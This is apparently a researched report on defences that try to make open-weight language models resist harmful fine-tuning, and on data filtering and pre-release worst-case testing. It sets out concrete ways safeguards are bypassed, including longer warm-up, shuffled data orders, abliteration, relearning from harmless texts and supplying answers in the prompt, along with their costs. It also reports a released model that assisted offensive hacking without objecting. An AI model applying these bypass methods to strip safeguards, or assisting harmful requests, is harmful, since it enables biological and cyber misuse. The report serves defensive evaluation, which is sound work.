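$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_{TR}\; \mathbb{E}_{attack \sim A_{train}}\big[\,L_{TR}(attack(\theta);\, D_{TR})\,\big] \;+\; \lambda_{retain}\; L_{retain}(\theta;\, D_{retain})$$

Training adjusts $\theta$, the weights the developer will publish, to make the whole expression as small as possible. $A_{train}$ is the set of simulated attacks, $attack(\theta)$ is the weights after one of them, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attacks drawn from the set. $L_{TR}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, measured on the dangerous texts $D_{TR}$, and it is low when the attack has failed. $L_{retain}$ measures the damage to ordinary ability on the harmless texts $D_{retain}$. $\lambda_{TR}$ and $\lambda_{retain}$ set how much each loss counts, and for biology they were 4 and 1.

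The damage to ordinary ability has two parts:

$$L_{retain} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{retain}}\big[\,L_{LM}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_{\theta}(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2\,\big]$$

For each harmless text $x$, $L_{LM}$ is the model's error in predicting the text, and $h_{\theta}(x)$ is the model's internal representation of the text. The weights at the start of the second stage are $\theta_0$. The last term adds up the squared differences between the current representation and the one at the start, so it grows as the model drifts from its earlier behaviour on ordinary text.

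Ordinary safety training measures harmful behaviour at $\theta$, the weights as published. TAR measures it at $attack(\theta)$.

### An example with one weight

A model with a single adjustable weight, $w$, shows why that matters. Suppose the answer to a dangerous question is stored elsewhere in the model and never changes, and $w$ only controls how likely the model is to give it. That probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, which is 50% when $w$ is 0 and 1.8% when $w$ is −4. An attacker fine-tunes the model to answer. If the learning rate, which scales each adjustment, is 1, each step raises $w$ by $1-p$.

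Ordinary refusal training might well stop at −4, since continuing to −8 would only reduce the probability from 1.8% to 0.03%. But from −4, four steps of the attack raise the probability to 40%, and a fifth raises it above 50%.

TAR would score each starting value using the result of a simulated attack, here one of four steps. Suppose $L_{TR}$ is the probability that the model answers after the attack, weighted by 4. Because a very low $w$ also spoils some ordinary answers in this example, $L_{retain}$ is $w^2/100$, weighted by 1. Starting from −4, the total is 4 × 0.398 + 0.16, or 1.75. Starting from −8, the attack raises $w$ only to about −4, and the total is 4 × 0.018 + 0.64, or 0.71. Starting from −12, the attack achieves almost nothing, but the lost ability brings the total to 1.44. Training would therefore favor −8 over the other two.

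The attacker now needs nine steps instead of five, but the answer is still in the model. An attacker who doubles the learning rate gets past 50% in five steps again. In a real model, the attacker can't raise the learning rate without limit, because too high a rate destroys what the model has learned. But this kind of defence still depends on how the attacker trains, which the attacker can change.

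### The tests of 2024

Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, without asking for dangerous information directly. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

The researchers ran 28 fine-tuning attacks, most lasting 1,000 steps and some lasting 5,000. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. With TAR, it scored 24.0% before any attack and an average of 31.3% afterwards. Models protected by the four other methods in the main comparison averaged between 57% and 60% after the same attacks. Results for chemistry and cybersecurity were similar. In the paper's summary, the researchers wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps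 of fine-tuning".

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five attacks on a version trained to refuse, prompts designed to get round refusals still succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

The protection also made the model less capable. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the version protected against biology questions scored 54.9% on the subjects it was supposed to keep, down from 67.3%. Tamirisa and colleagues called this a modest trade-off. TAR also left a serious gap, because they reported that it did not withstand parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common and inexpensive method that adjusts only a small share of the weights.

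### What small changes did to the results

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of the attacks on the protected model. They ran each attack five times with the original program, texts and settings, but shuffled the training examples into a different random order for each run. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. In the reruns, each attack raised the score above 60% at least once, not far below the unprotected model's score.

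Runs also succeeded more reliably when the team replaced the original training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face. Neither change required a new idea, since an attacker could try again after a failed run or use the standard software from the start.

Qi and colleagues then looked at why some attacks failed. In the first few steps, the calculated adjustments to the weights became very large and the model's error jumped, probably because such large changes damaged the model. Attackers can avoid this with warm-up, a common technique in which the learning rate starts very low and rises gradually. One of the original attacks used 30 warm-up steps. When Qi and colleagues used 100 and then lowered the learning rate smoothly, the attack worked consistently and needed no more computing than before.

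This suggests that TAR had made the start of fine-tuning unstable without removing what the model knew. In another experiment that supports this reading, the team fine-tuned the protected model only on texts about the harmless biology that TAR was supposed to leave alone, and much of its dangerous knowledge came back. Those texts should not have taught it that knowledge, so it must still have had most of it.

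The protection on the first published version of the model could be bypassed without fine-tuning. The model scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the test questions into its usual conversation format and had people or another AI model read its written answers. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to their supposedly harmless training data, which contained a good deal of the dangerous material. They cleaned the data and trained a new version, which no longer had this weakness but often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

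The new protected version had lost more ability than its MMLU result suggested. Its score was 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and 21.1% on programming problems, compared with 54.7%. It also answered more of the harmful requests in one test of refusals, 18.8% compared with 4.3%, perhaps because the extra training had disturbed its earlier refusal training. A carburettor seal doesn't affect how a car drives, but this protection weakened the model so much that few people would choose to use it.

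### A standard borrowed from safes

Qi and colleagues' main complaint was that the claims made for such defences went beyond what the tests showed. They did not conclude that the defences are worthless. They drew a comparison with burglary ratings for safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know which tools and how much time the rating covers, and don't take it to mean that the safe is impossible to open.

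They proposed that anyone claiming a durable safeguard should say exactly which changes to the weights it is meant to survive, then test that range thoroughly, including with attacks designed against that defence. Testers should use well-established attack software, repeat each attack with different random orders, and report the worst result. They should also check a wide range of ordinary abilities and other safety behaviour. Before saying a model has "unlearned" something, they should try different question formats and fine-tune it on unrelated material to see whether the knowledge returns.

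Reporting the worst result matters because a real attacker would use whichever attack worked, and an average depends on which attacks the tester includes. Of the 28 original attacks, 20 were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same biology texts. Only two used the parameter-efficient method that succeeded, so they barely affected the average.

The revised paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), reduces the claim in its summary from thousands of steps to hundreds, and its attacks last 500 steps by default. Tamirisa and colleagues explain that a software bug had overridden their random settings, so the test attacks presented examples in orders the model had already seen during its protective training. After they fixed the bug, resistance at 1,000 steps varied from run to run, but it was consistent up to 500 steps in nearly all the attacks.

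The attacks by Qi and colleagues lasted 1,000 steps, so they don't directly refute the revised claim. But the revised results have weaknesses too. Across 26 attacks, the final biology score averaged 35.2%. It stayed at 30% or below in 18 of them but ended between 43% and 68% in the other eight. The training also lowered ordinary ability, as measured by MMLU, by an average of 10.6 percentage points over the three subjects.

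A result in the revised paper shows how much TAR's protection depended on the list of attacks simulated in training. An early version had failed against attackers who fine-tuned first on harmless texts and then on dangerous ones. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of that attack to the training, the average score after this attack dropped from 58.7% to 29.7%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. That is true before release, but developers can't patch copies people have already downloaded. The European moped rules of 1997 had a similar weakness, because they protected a list of parts and tuners began modifying the electronics instead.

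Honest users, such as businesses, could still adapt a TAR-protected model to their own work, as long as their data contained nothing close to the protected subject. Fine-tuning the biology-protected model on economics texts raised its economics score by five percentage points, while its score on the dangerous questions rose by only two.

### Scrambled representations and self-destruction

Other defences change the model's internal representations of harmful material. RepNoise trains the model until those representations look like random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. But Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning it on just 100 harmless examples largely undid these refusals. A related method, representation rerouting, trains the model so that its representations of harmful requests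 are unrelated to its original ones.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, compared several defences on the same Llama model, including RepNoise, which Rosati had led the work on. The team fine-tuned each protected model to bring back its knowledge of dangerous biology and counted how many steps this took. At a learning rate of 0.00001, rerouting lasted about 23 steps, RepNoise 30 and TAR 66. At half that rate, TAR lasted 126 steps. At a tenth of the original rate, the TAR model still scored only 31% after 510 steps.

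A claim that a model resists 500 steps therefore means little without the learning rate, because the attacker chooses the rate. In this test, a higher rate made TAR fail almost eight times sooner. TAR was still the most durable of the three, but at the rates an attacker would prefer, it lasted only two or three times as long as the others.

Self-destructing models are meant to become useless when someone fine-tunes them for harm. The European rules for light motorcycles similarly required the steel sleeve to break or stop the engine if an owner tried to remove it.

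SEAM, a recent method of this kind, trains a model so that each step an attacker takes towards harmful answers also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. Training on any set of examples moves a model's weights in a direction that improves its performance on them. SEAM compares the direction that improves harmful answers with the direction that improves ordinary ones, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. It then trains the model to push this number towards −1.

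This works only if the attacker moves the weights in the expected direction. Abliteration, an editing method that suppresses the model's refusal pattern, doesn't move them in that direction, so the damage may never happen.

### Slowing the attacker's learning

Rosati and colleagues argue that many of these defences work by slowing the attacker's learning, and they looked for the best possible way to do this. Fine-tuning goes wrong if its steps are too large for the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the slope of the error changes as the weights move. Sharper curvature therefore requires smaller steps, which slows learning. Their method, SpecDef, increases the curvature enormously without changing the model's answers.

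For example, suppose a model only multiplies its input by 2, and an attacker wants it to multiply by 3. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the usual squared-error loss, the first training step moves the weight from 2 to 2.1, and further steps move it steadily closer to 3.

Now the developer replaces the 2 with two weights, 2,000 and 0.001. Their product is still 2, so every answer stays the same. But a small change in the second weight now has 2,000 times the effect, which makes the calculated adjustment 2,000 times as large. The attacker's first step moves the second weight from 0.001 to about 200, so the model multiplies its input by roughly 400,000 instead of 2. To avoid this, the attacker has to cut the learning rate to less than about five millionths of what it was. That is far too small to train the rest of the model, and the changes may be lost when the computer rounds the weights.

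SpecDef does this to the strongest components of selected weight matrices, the large grids of numbers that hold most of a model's weights. It also adds a layer after each matrix to cancel the effect. The process takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. By comparison, TAR simulates 48,000 attack steps during its 750 cycles.

In the example, though, an attacker who notices the two weights can multiply them and get the 2 back. Rosati and colleagues proved more generally that, for a broad class of methods that slow learning, including SpecDef, an attacker who knows enough can restore fast learning with only a linear increase in the model's size. They concluded that stopping determined attackers will require something other than slower learning.

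They still think such methods are useful against accidents. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service has no reason to look for hidden scaling in the weights. If fine-tuning fails, the company may notice that it is about to alter a protected model and stop. But a defence that slows all fine-tuning equally also hinders honest users.

### New attacks and defences in 2026

Most of this research assumes that attackers will fine-tune. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, published in May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav instead tried abliteration against SEAM and TAR. On one set of harmful requests, the SEAM version of an 8-billion-weight Llama model gave harmful answers 2% of the time before the attack and 73% afterwards. On another set, the rate rose from 0% to 96%. The unprotected model reached 85% and 97%, so SEAM's protection had almost disappeared.

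TAR held up better, with its rate of harmful answers rising from 5% to 26% on the first set and from 4% to 62% on the second. On a third set, the TAR version gave harmful answers 29% of the time before any attack, and the paper gives two very different figures for the rate afterwards, 33% and 77%. The researchers trained TAR with simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original, so they may have been testing a weaker version.

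These rates overstate the strength of a single attack, because the team made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any one of them answered it. But an attacker would not need all 96, since ten versions chosen in advance on other requests achieved 85% of the full success rate on average. Forcing the model's reply to begin cooperatively usually added only a few percentage points by itself for models of this size.

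The researchers proposed including abliteration in the protective training, and doing so reduced the attacks' success by 10% to 20%. As with TAR's patch, the defence improved against an attack once its developers had accounted for it.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) aims to reduce the computation needed to simulate long attacks. TAR runs a new attack for every adjustment it makes to the protected model. The paper's method, PATCHER, runs one long attack, records the total change to the weights, and reuses that change for many adjustments in a row. These adjustments train the model to respond safely both with the change added and without it. The researchers show that training works better when the simulated attack is about as long as the real one, and that reusing an attack for a limited time adds little error.

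The main tests of PATCHER used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. After an attack using one collection of harmful examples, the model trained with PATCHER gave harmful answers to 18.2% of the requests in a standard test, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training and 91.2% for one trained with TAR. But an attacker can choose the examples as well as the learning rate, and with another collection PATCHER's rate was 71.4%, close to the ordinary model's 76.1%. The paper's summary gives reductions of 53% to 68% in successful attacks on three tests, but those figures all come from the first collection, where PATCHER did best.

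TAR's results are hard to reconcile. It was the most durable of the three methods compared above, but the least durable in the PATCHER tests and only partly effective against abliteration. Each team trained its own version, on different models and for different purposes, and TAR seems sensitive to these choices. Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench found little overall benefit from training models to resist tampering.

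### Measuring resistance over time

Most tests compare a model before and after an attack. Two models may end up in the same state even though one resisted for 400 steps and the other failed after 50. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore test each model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and combine the results in one number, the tamper resistance integral:

$$TRI = \int_0^T Safety(t) \cdot Capability(t)\; dt$$

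Here $t$ is the number of steps so far and $T$ is the total. Safety is the share of dangerous biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. The published values run from 0 to 1. Because the two are multiplied, a model has to do reasonably well on both to score well. For example, a safety of 0.6 and a capability of 0.6 give 0.36, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09.

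Of eleven models, Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, although it had no special protection against tampering. TAR came last with 0.145 (0.161 in the paper's text). Its safety score of 0.917 was very high, but its capability score was only 0.144. It gave few correct dangerous answers mainly because it gave few correct answers of any kind.

Whether this counts against TAR depends on what the defence is for. Tamirisa and colleagues noticed that their model often lost its general ability during attacks, but considered this acceptable because preserving that ability is up to the attacker. On that view, an attack that breaks the model has failed. TamperTest would give a low score even to a perfect self-destructing model, because such a model is designed to collapse under attack. A better test would count ordinary ability before the attack in the model's favour, and count ability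 after the attack against it only if dangerous knowledge had also returned.

The smaller differences in the ranking mean little. A Llama 3 model with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and an unprotected model scored 0.316, but the unprotected model was the newer Llama 3.1. Each test also used only 100 questions, so chance can easily move a score by several percentage points.

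### What it costs to get through

Tamirisa and colleagues say their method raises an attacker's initial costs, but that attackers can eventually get round it and it should supplement other measures. Qi and colleagues agree that a defence may be useful if it raises the average attacker's costs, even if the best attackers still succeed. Regulators have accepted that kind of argument before, for example in the half-hour and $20 test for carburettor seals.

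The cost of attacking TAR can be roughly estimated from the published attacks. Qi and colleagues calculated that one of their successful 1,000-step attacks took about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations. A data-centre processor that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need a little under 40 minutes, which would cost about $2 at $3 an hour. Even five attempts with different random orders would cost only around $10.

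That leaves out the work of discovering that a longer warm-up would help, which took a team of specialists. But they published their code, so later attackers can use it. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, adds that attackers may have an AI model to help with the engineering. Defences that rely on attackers' lack of skill would then lose much of their value, and the main obstacle left would be the cost of computing. The essay calls the remaining barriers "frighteningly low".

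Larger models would be more expensive to attack, but also more expensive to protect. TAR needed eight data-centre processors for a model with 8 billion weights, and its developers list scaling as an unsolved problem. Nearly all the results above come from models of that size or smaller, while the leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger. A defence might work better on models that large, but nobody has shown this.

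The harm to honest users is easier to see. In the early tests, the protected model that best resisted tampering could no longer do school mathematics. A developer competing for users has little reason to publish such a model, especially when removing the protection may cost an attacker only a few dollars and one successful attacker can share the unprotected model with everyone else.

These methods are easier to justify as protection against accidental damage, because a user who means no harm won't try five random orders or look up a longer warm-up. But RepNoise failed after 100 harmless examples, so a developer would also have to test the protection against ordinary fine-tuning. All of these defences start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Leaving that material out of the training data gives an attacker much less to recover, and the Forum essay describes this as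 the biggest advance so far.

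## Filtering training data and testing the worst version before release

Developers have two alternatives to trying to block access to what a model already knows. They can remove dangerous documents from the training data, so that the model never learns from them. Or they can assume that someone will strip out the safeguards, strip them out themselves before release, and publish the model only if the altered version seems safe enough. Filtering has done well in experiments on biology, but it is much less likely to work for hacking. Testing an altered model can cover both subjects, though the result depends heavily on what the developer compares that model with.

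### Leaving dangerous biology out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch to test whether a model could be kept from learning dangerous biology. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on the same text with selected documents removed.

The team started with 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons, and had an AI model list their key terms. A program then searched the training text for those terms. It immediately kept about 92% of the training documents because they contained fewer than two of them. The strictest filter removed all the rest, including a good deal of harmless biology. For example, it would remove an article on food poisoning that used two of the terms.

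A less strict version of the filter passed the flagged documents to a classifier, a small model trained to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology. The team used this version only in the final stage of training, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The team tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, which TAR's developers had also used. Many of these questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another test, they scored each possible answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them.

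On that second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, filtering helped less than circuit breaking, which reroutes a finished model's internal representations of dangerous text. The filtered models lost no measurable ability in other subjects, whereas the cleaned-up version of TAR could barely do school mathematics. But the team trained these modest models only until the unfiltered one could answer half of WMDP's biology questions, so a loss of more advanced skills could have gone unnoticed.

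### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge to the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the original collection of biology documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier defences had failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not add the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

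An attacker has to teach a filtered model the harmful answers before it can give them, whereas a model with only refusal training has already learned them. Removing a filtered model's refusals therefore gains the attacker little, just as polishing a moped's ports gained riders nothing once manufacturers made the ports smooth at the factory.

However, running ten thousand steps is not expensive. The team's attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that each attack would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues themselves point out that anyone who can run 100 steps has what they need to run thousands more.

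Finding something to train on may be harder. The attacks used a ready-made collection of documents, whose creators reported spending more than $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions. A real attacker would need more dangerous material and the expertise to recognise it, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest could cost tens of thousands of dollars. This estimate is loose, because an attacker doesn't need the test questions and nobody has established how good the documents have to be.

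An attacker can also skip the training and put the information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but only until someone fine-tuned the model. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer.

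This matters because many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the information, a person could find it without the model. That is true of a single fact, but less convincing for a long project where the user has to know what to look for. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

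The team also tried adding false biology to the training text, hoping that an attacker would have to correct the model as well as teach it. This failed to bring any clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

### Filtering in later experiments

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They also tried removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a document on another subject, such as a history of a war, may contain one paragraph on treating wounds.

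Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. Removing whole documents made the largest model as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Removing single tokens made it as bad as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. This trend is encouraging, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 1,500 times larger than the largest model tested.

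Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse questions on the filtered subject, though developers might worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about something it doesn't know. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents did badly because it refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

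Other results from 2026 are less favourable. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine, and measured how much medical text a filtered model needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. A model with about 1 billion weights, filtered by removing whole documents, needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. *Deep Ignorance* had reported resistance to 300 million tokens.

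The two figures measure different things. A model can quickly pick up the vocabulary and style of medical articles, which alone improves its predictions, whereas WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts. Medicine also appears in many kinds of writing, so some of it gets past any filter. Still, the several-thousandfold gap is a good reason not to quote the 300 million as a general measure of how long filtering lasts.

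Glarou and Jaggi increased resistance by adding a second measure. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. The attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many, though that is still perhaps only a few hundred research papers' worth of text. On medical questions, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attack they tested.

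Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. The team removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but stayed about as good at other tasks, and the effect was greater in larger models.

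Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. But most protein sequences are in public databases, so an attacker can easily find the data. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it may also be necessary to restrict access to the models or to the most dangerous data. Their tests measured general skill with viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to make a weapon.

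### Why facts are easier to leave out than skills

OpenAI mildly filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. Its closed model o4-mini had no such reduction, yet gpt-oss and o4-mini did about equally well on biology after OpenAI removed the refusals from both. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the filtering brought no easy gains.

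This doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*, because removing half the material on a subject is very different from removing all of it. If ten documents describe the same procedure, a model can learn it from five. But the result shows that an outsider learns very little from the statement "we filtered the training data". Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't state how much they removed, which makes the conflicting results hard to compare.

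The subject of the filtered data matters as well as the amount. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post by the American AI developer Thinking Machines, much of biology rests on specific findings, such as which reagents work and under what conditions. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily work them out, so a developer can remove the knowledge by finding those documents and filtering them out.

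Filtering works less well for programming, because a model needs the same understanding of what code does, and how it goes wrong, to find a security flaw as to repair one. It can learn this from ordinary software, bug reports and textbooks, so removing every guide to hacking would leave most of the skill in place. If developers removed enough data to destroy the skill, nobody would want the model for programming. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence in cybersecurity as an unsolved problem for filtering.

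Filtering also does little to prevent behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as being abusive or attempting to answer a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and Casper and colleagues add that it has done poorly on niche scientific topics. The narrowest filter is therefore not necessarily the best. This may be because a model can fill a small gap from what it knows about the rest of the field. Thinking Machines likewise warns that a capable model might work out what a filter removed. If so, filtering could become less effective as models reason better, even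 in biology.

### Attacking gpt-oss before its release

A developer that can't filter out a capability can at least test how dangerous the model would be if someone altered it. American regulators did something similar when they tested cars at every carburettor setting a mechanic could easily reach. Fine-tuning has no fixed limit like the range of a carburettor screw, so the developer has to decide how much effort to assume users would put into it.

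Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed that an attacker modifying gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the company's two models, would have strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

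OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for answering harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web while working through problems, using public and internal collections of questions. In early experiments, it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

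For cybersecurity, the team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line, hacking tools and a web browser, but they blocked websites that contained the solutions.

It compared the results with o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

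In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on every internal test but one, where it scored a point higher. It answered written questions well but remained worse than human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about three to five points more than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. On most tests, though, some other open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the hostile training.

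The cybersecurity training had little effect. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but by less than the margin of error, and it remained below o3. Without hints, neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed because of ordinary mistakes, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach.

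OpenAI had postponed the release in July 2025 to allow more safety testing, according to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions the company then had to answer: whether attackers could bring the model up to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even strong fine-tuning had not brought the model up to High. The comparison with other open-weight models suggested that the advance in biology would be small, and OpenAI published the weights.

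### A baseline that moves

Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse biology requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. The comparison is weaker than it looks because OpenAI can monitor o3 and ban users, so an open-weight model could do more harm than o3 even if it is less capable.

The comparison with other open-weight models has a different fault, which is that the baseline rises whenever someone publishes a better model. Suppose developers score danger from 0 to 100, the best public model scores 50, and each new release may exceed the best public one by three points. After ten releases the score can reach 80, although every release passed. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach a high level of risk this way without any single large step.

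Even in 2025 the baseline was high in some areas. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the best open and closed models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on one of the company's biology tests. The baseline has risen a lot since then. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity and biology, and it refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks. A developer that promises not to add to the risk from GLM-5.2 can therefore release a model far more capable than gpt-oss.

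The best defence of the comparison is that withholding a new model prevents little harm if attackers can already download an equally capable one. This is a good argument about any one release, but it is much less convincing as a rule for all developers, because each release would then help to justify the next.

A fixed ceiling would limit the drift. In the example above, a ceiling of 60 would have stopped the fourth release. OpenAI required its model to stay both below High and close to its rivals, and Wallace and colleagues recommend that other developers use both tests. But CFG points out that developers have no shared standards for such decisions and rely on their own judgment. A company can set its ceiling high, or raise it when a competitor releases a better model.

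Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review how much risk has built up across releases. They also argue that the limit on this risk should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, which fewer people can modify.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes a more specific test. Equal benchmark scores would be one consideration, but the developer would also have to say which groups a release would reach, what else those groups could already use, and what protection could be ready by when. This is more work than comparing scores, but others could later check the developer's claims.

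### What later tools could draw out

A test before release shows what the developer's own staff got out of the model, but someone else may get more. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also never restored the biology text that OpenAI had removed from the training data before pretraining, which might have helped an attacker more than practice at reasoning. Users can also keep applying new techniques to the published weights for years.

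Few attackers in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's training methods, which strengthens the team's case. The team also tried several other ways of improving the hacking results, such as having the model generate several next moves and choose the best, and none added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts helped more, but the team estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker can make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but 367 attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

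That makes the result a good estimate of what an attacker could do with the model in 2025, but a poor one for later years. A developer can allow for this by requiring the altered model to fall well short of the limit. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests after significant changes in areas such as tools or training methods. Developers can use tests repeated after release to warn defenders and help decide what to do with the next model, but they can't undo the first release.

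### What developers disclosed in 2026

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines published a second example later that year. It fine-tuned versions of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found that these versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models offered.

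As the post describes it, this test was more limited than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines removed the refusals but does not mention training the models to be better at biology or hacking. It also gives its conclusions without scores and compares the risk only with that of models already public. However, four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. The company also considered whether the model's ability to handle images and sound would make harmful uses easier, because it regarded matching existing models as necessary but not sufficient.

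Z.AI instead released GLM-5.3 in stages. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped to write, report that selected security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The early stages let the company look for problems while it could still withhold the weights. The framework calls hostile fine-tuning tests a necessary step for open-weight releases, but its account of GLM-5.3 includes no results from such a test.

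Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Forkast reports that an assessment found its safeguards "did not prevent" the model from attempting to exploit security flaws, and that it helped with offensive operations without objecting. These findings describe the model as released, so they don't establish how much more an attacker could get by fine-tuning it. Moonshot later said it had weakened the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That information would be more useful with a test of how easily fine-tuning restores the ability.

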